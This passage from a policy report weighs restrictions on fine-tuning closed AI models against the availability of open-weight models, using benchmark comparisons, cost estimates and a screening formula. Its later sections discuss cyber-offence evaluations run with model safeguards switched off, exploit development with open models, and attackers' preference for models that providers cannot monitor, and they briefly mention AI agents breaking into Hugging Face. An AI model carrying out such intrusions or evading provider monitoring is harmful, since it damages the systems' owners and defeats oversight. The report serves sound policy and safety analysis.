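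Expertise is harder to judge from the preview. The government may know which foreign groups are trying to obtain a model, which OpenAI can't easily find out, but OpenAI knows far more about the model itself. The Federation objects that the NSA both sets the threshold for covered models and decides which models cross it, so no outside expert can catch its errors. An intelligence agency would also be a strange choice to assess a gene therapy project. The regulator would need biologists for Linden, accountants for a tax firm and perhaps chemists for someone else, whereas a standards body or auditor could hire such experts as cases required.

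Published criteria with outside audits look better than licensing for most fine-tuning. They would cost small applicants less and give officials fewer chances to reward friends. The developer would still make each decision but would have to explain refusals in terms others could check. Licensing makes more sense for a model that could help someone kill many people, because a private company shouldn't make the final decision on a risk that large, and officials would have few enough applicants to examine each one properly.

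However, none of the three designs would help Linden if the developer stopped selling fine-tuning or charged more than Linden could pay, and neither would an appeal. To prevent that, a law would have to require developers to offer fine-tuning on fair terms, which would force them to let outsiders retrain their most dangerous products.

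## Whether open-weight models make up for exclusion

A firm that every closed developer turns away can still fine-tune an open-weight model. Whether this makes up for the exclusion depends on the task, because the best open models match closed ones at some kinds of work and are well behind at others. Attackers can use open models too, which weakens the case for restricting closed ones.

### How far open models lag

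Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines models' results on many tests into one score. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had been about four months behind the best closed ones since January, an average gap of 8 points. But a refused firm isn't missing a chance to fine-tune the best closed models, because hardly anyone outside the developers can do that. The gap looks different when the comparison includes the closed models that customers can actually fine-tune:

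| Model | Epoch AI's score | Who can fine-tune it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (closed) | 137.6 | Recently active OpenAI customers, until January 2027 |
| gpt-oss-120b (open, from OpenAI) | 140.8 | Anyone with the hardware |
| GPT-5 (closed) | 150.0 | Customers Microsoft invites |
| Kimi K2.6 (open, from Moonshot AI) | 151.6 | Anyone with the hardware |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (closed) | 159.4 | No public offer |

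The difference between GPT-5 and Kimi K2.6 is well within the margin of error, so a firm that Microsoft doesn't invite to fine-tune GPT-5 can start from an open model that is about as strong. The firm is 8 points behind companies that prompt GPT-5.5 Pro, but it can usually prompt that model too, unless the developer has barred the firm altogether.

Open models have roughly kept pace since then. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December. The lag varies by task, though. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of about seven months on a visual reasoning test about furniture assembly. Some online analysts found a gap almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones, which developers can train for. Part of that difference may come from hosting companies that run open models badly.

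Open models are also further behind at hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports its tests in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a long simulated attack on a company's network, it got only as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so open models seemed to be catching up. But it warned that they might not repeat the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April. In October, Epoch AI estimated that the newer GLM-5.3 lagged by six to seven months, which gives no sign that the gap is still narrowing.

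### Where a fine-tuned open model is good enough

Mo and colleagues' warranty project is encouraging because their small fine-tuned model did better than large commercial models that were only prompted. The task suited a small model because there were two million past claims to learn from and the same kinds of repair kept coming up.

Some open models compete with closed ones even before a customer trains them. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a financial research benchmark, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. Moonshot markets the model for finance, so finance is probably one of its better subjects. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its business.

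GLM-5.3 is also a good example of how much further training can add. Z.ai started from the same base model as for GLM-5.2, so all of the improvement came from later training. Z.ai's *GLM-5.3*, the model's download page, compares both versions with two closed models:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional work (GDPval-AA v2) | 1508 | 1769 | 1743 | 1730 |
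| Software engineering (DeepSWE) | 46.2 | 66.9 | 69.7 | 72.7 |
| Exploiting software flaws within two hours (ExploitGym) | 29 | 105 | 181 | 216 |

In a test of professional work run by the independent company Artificial Analysis, the extra training took the model from well below both closed models to slightly above them. In exploiting software flaws, GLM-5.3 solved more than three times as many tasks as its predecessor but only about half as many as GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is rough because Z.ai took the closed models' scores from elsewhere, as the Italian technology company noze points out in its *GLM-5.3*.

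A small firm shouldn't expect gains like these from a few hundred examples. Z.ai has its own research staff and presumably used far more computing power than a customer would.

There is also much less evidence on the comparison that matters most to Alder, the twelve-person company that makes claims software. If its competitor Brandt can fine-tune GPT-5, Alder needs to know how a fine-tuned open model compares with a fine-tuned closed one. Showing that the open model beats a closed one that has only a prompt doesn't answer this. Costa and Vicente trained both kinds on the same data, but they measured misalignment, not usefulness. Few outsiders can run such a comparison on recent models, because most can't fine-tune the closed ones.

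An open model is a poor substitute when a customer needs the best available general ability or, like some researchers, wants to study the closed model itself. It may also disappoint a security firm that looks for flaws in its clients' software, since that work requires the same skills as ExploitGym.

### What a small team can buy

A small team can fine-tune open-weight models without owning the computers. Costa and Vicente used Thinking Machines' Tinker service to train Qwen models with up to 397 billion weights. In February, Amazon's Bedrock began offering reinforcement fine-tuning of two much smaller open models, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs* (2026). Customers can examine copies of the model saved partway through training, which Schreiber and Goldstein couldn't get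 for GPT-4o.

Crusoe, a cloud company, lets customers fine-tune Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemma and other model families. According to Help Net Security's *Crusoe brings serverless fine-tuning to AI model development*, the service trains only a small set of added weights, as Mo and colleagues did, and customers can stop paying once the model no longer improves. They can also download the result and run it elsewhere. If Crusoe closed the service, Alder would keep its model, unlike OpenAI's fine-tuning customers.

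The data company Snowflake has a similar service in public preview that can also adjust all of a model's weights. Snowflake claims that it costs "up to 61%" less than competing services, but a typical customer may save much less.

Snowflake's tutorial *Own Your Intelligence* better illustrates the scale of a small project. It trains Qwen3-8B, a model about the size of the one in the warranty project, on 200 decisions by a fictional distributor about when to reorder stock. The job takes about 20 to 30 minutes on eight Nvidia H200 chips. The tutorial doesn't list Snowflake's price, but Vultr, another cloud company, advertises a newer Nvidia chip, the B200, from $3.50 an hour. At that price, eight chips would cost $14 for half an hour.

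A customer would still have to prepare the examples, run several attempts and check the results. The tutorial tests the model on only 20 products, so one mistake changes its accuracy by 5 percentage points. Alder should use a few hundred claims that an adjuster has checked, which would probably cost more than the training.

### Hosting costs

Running a private model can cost much more than training it. The tutorial hosts the finished model on four chips. At $3.50 an hour each, they would cost about $10,000 for a month of continuous use. A model of that size should fit on one chip, which would cost about $2,500 a month.

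The leading open models are far larger. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights and would need most of a server with eight B200s, which would cost about $20,000 a month at the same price. Kimi K3 wouldn't fit on one such server, because its files take up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison, a software developer who writes about AI. The expense matters less to a bank than to Alder, which might send the model only a few hundred claims a day and leave it idle most of the time.

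Alder could reduce the cost by sharing chips with other customers. Bedrock, for instance, runs fine-tuned models on demand, so a customer doesn't have to reserve hardware. But the models Bedrock offered for reinforcement fine-tuning in February were much smaller than GLM-5.3. The best open model that a small firm can afford to train and run may therefore be quite different from the best one available. However, Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware caught up with the frontier within a year.

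### Licences that restrict large hosts

Some open-weight developers have added their own access restrictions. *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) quotes a clause in GLM-5.3's licence that requires some companies to pass a security review by Z.ai before they use the model commercially. The clause applies to companies that sell access to models and that, together with their affiliates, earn more than $10 billion in any 12 months. Z.ai decides what the review involves. Brand and Lambert point out that the licence doesn't define "affiliates".

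According to noze, which read the licence file, selling access includes selling fine-tuning but not building the model into particular features of a product. Alder could therefore train GLM-5.3 and put it in its claims software without a review, but Amazon or Microsoft would have to pass one before offering the model to Alder as a service. Most closed tiers, by contrast, are easiest for large companies to enter.

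Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 has a much lower threshold. A company that sells access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates earn more than $20 million a year. Interconnected, a technology blog, calls this figure "comically low", because almost every cloud platform exceeds it. Willison noted that seven companies were nevertheless offering Kimi K3 through one marketplace when Moonshot released the weights in July. TechInformed reports that purely internal use is exempt from these conditions.

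Mistral, a French developer, went further with its coding model Devstral 2, whose standard licence bars companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue from using it. That wouldn't affect Alder, but it might well affect Brandt, which has 3,000 employees.

Customers can avoid these conditions by choosing another model. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. Google and Meta have adopted Apache 2.0, which is similarly permissive.

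### Customers who refuse Chinese models

Several of the strongest open models are Chinese, and some organisations won't use them. Cursor is considering dropping them, and according to Interconnected, there is a new risk of a US ban on Kimi. A small supplier can face the same problem without a ban. If one of Alder's insurer clients prohibits Chinese models, Alder must either lose that client or train a second model.

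Alder could use an American or European model instead, although it might be weaker. On 3 December, Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's open-weight Ergo 177 days behind. By that comparison, avoiding Chinese models would put Alder nearly three months further behind. Mistral has also released the weights of its Large 4 model. A few months' lag may hardly matter for sorting and explaining warranty claims, but it would matter more to a company selling a coding assistant.

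### Why substitutes cut both ways

A developer can argue that refusing Alder does little damage because Alder can train an open model, and a critic can argue that refusing an attacker prevents little harm for the same reason. Each argument leaves out the effect that the other describes.

The earlier condition for a worthwhile screen, p·d·H > (1−p)·f·L, can include both. Let H now be the harm that stopping an attacker would avert if there were no open models, and L the loss that a wrongful refusal would cause. If an attacker can still do a share s of that harm with an open model, and a refused firm can still get a share r of the lost value from one, the screen is worth having when

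p·d·H·(1−s) > (1−p)·f·L·(1−r)

Rearranging this gives the ratio of H to L at which the screen breaks even:

H/L = [(1−p)·f / (p·d)] × (1−r)/(1−s)

With the illustrative figures from the earlier screening example, the part in square brackets is about 125. The substitutes then change the result as follows:

| Harm still possible (s) | Value still available (r) | Break-even H/L |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | About 125 |
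| 0.5 | 0.5 | About 125 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | About 50 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | About 312 |

If attackers keep half of their opportunities and legitimate firms keep 80% of the value, the screen prevents half as much harm but causes only a fifth as much loss, so it becomes easier to justify. If attackers instead keep 80% and firms keep half, it prevents only a fifth as much harm and causes half as much loss, so it is much harder to justify.

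When s and r are equal, they cancel out of the formula, however good open models become. But as both rise, a refusal prevents less harm and causes less loss. With both at 0.9, each effect would be only a tenth of its original size, and the cost of checking 100,000 applicants, which the formula leaves out, might exceed the benefit.

The figures for GLM-5.3 suggest that s is lower than r. It did as well as the closed models in professional work, which is what most business customers want, but only about half as well as GPT-5.6 Sol in exploiting software flaws. If that pattern holds more widely, open models make it easier to justify refusing customers access to the most dangerous closed models. But benchmarks are a crude guide to harm and value, and both shares depend on things they don't measure.

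### How to measure what legitimate firms keep

To estimate r, a developer could take a random sample of firms that would fail its screening and let them fine-tune both the closed model and an open one. Each firm would use the same data for both models and test them on its own work. The sample would need to include small firms, and the calculation would need to subtract the firms' costs of training, hosting and maintaining each model.

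Suppose a fine-tuned closed model would save Alder $100,000 a year after all costs. The open model is slightly less accurate and would save it $95,000 before hosting. If Alder rents one chip continuously for about $31,000 a year, it keeps $64,000 and r is 0.64. If it can share a chip for $5,000 a year, it keeps $90,000 and r is 0.9. Here the price of hosting matters more than the difference in accuracy. A large company that already has spare chips would get a higher r from the same model.

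The value of r for the whole group should also reflect how much each firm has at stake. If 99 firms can replace everything they lost but the hundredth can't develop a valuable medicine, an average that counts every firm equally would be misleading. Linden, which works on gene therapies, could be that hundredth firm, and it wouldn't know how much it had lost without trying its 6,000 laboratory results on both models.

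Defenders' losses also belong in r. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The open model was evidently useful, but that doesn't show how much more a specialised closed model would have helped.

### How to measure what attackers keep

s depends heavily on what counts as success. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared Kimi K3 with leading American models. UK AISI and CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards, which makes the comparison relevant to an attacker who has removed a model's refusals.

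In a simulated network attack with 32 steps, Kimi K3 completed 17 on average and the best closed models completed 28.5. The ratio suggests an s of about 0.6. But Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in only one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best closed models, which suggests an s of about 0.15. In a separate test, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The best closed models did so on 20 of 41 tasks on average, which would make s zero by that measure.

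None of these figures measures s directly, because harm doesn't rise in proportion to a score. An attacker who gets halfway into a network may steal something valuable or nothing at all. The attacker can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one success. AISI estimated that a run of the same attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, so ten attempts at a similar price would cost less than $500. The simulation had no defenders, though, and failed attempts against a real company might alert its security staff.

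Open models can already help with realistic attacks. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 to develop. An attacker may also prefer a somewhat weaker open model because no provider can monitor their use or ban them. This would make s higher than a comparison of abilities suggests.

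A controlled trial on harmless tasks that require similar skills would give a better estimate. Researchers could give one group of novices a closed model without its refusals, a second group a fine-tuned open model and a third group no model. If 30% of the first group, 20% of the second and 10% of the third succeeded, the closed model would have raised the success rate by 20 percentage points and the open model by 10, so s would be about 0.5. Researchers would still have to estimate how often success in the laboratory leads to harm outside it.

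Researchers would need separate trials for biology and hacking, since AISI warns that its cyber results don't support conclusions about other abilities. They would also have to let the group with the open model fine-tune it properly. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

Both shares would need to be measured again whenever a much stronger open model came out. Kimi K2.6 caught up with GPT-5 on Epoch AI's general index about eight months after GPT-5's release, so both shares are probably higher for GPT-5 now than when it was new. However, r still depends on whether a refused firm can afford to host an open model of that size and whether its customers accept a Chinese one.
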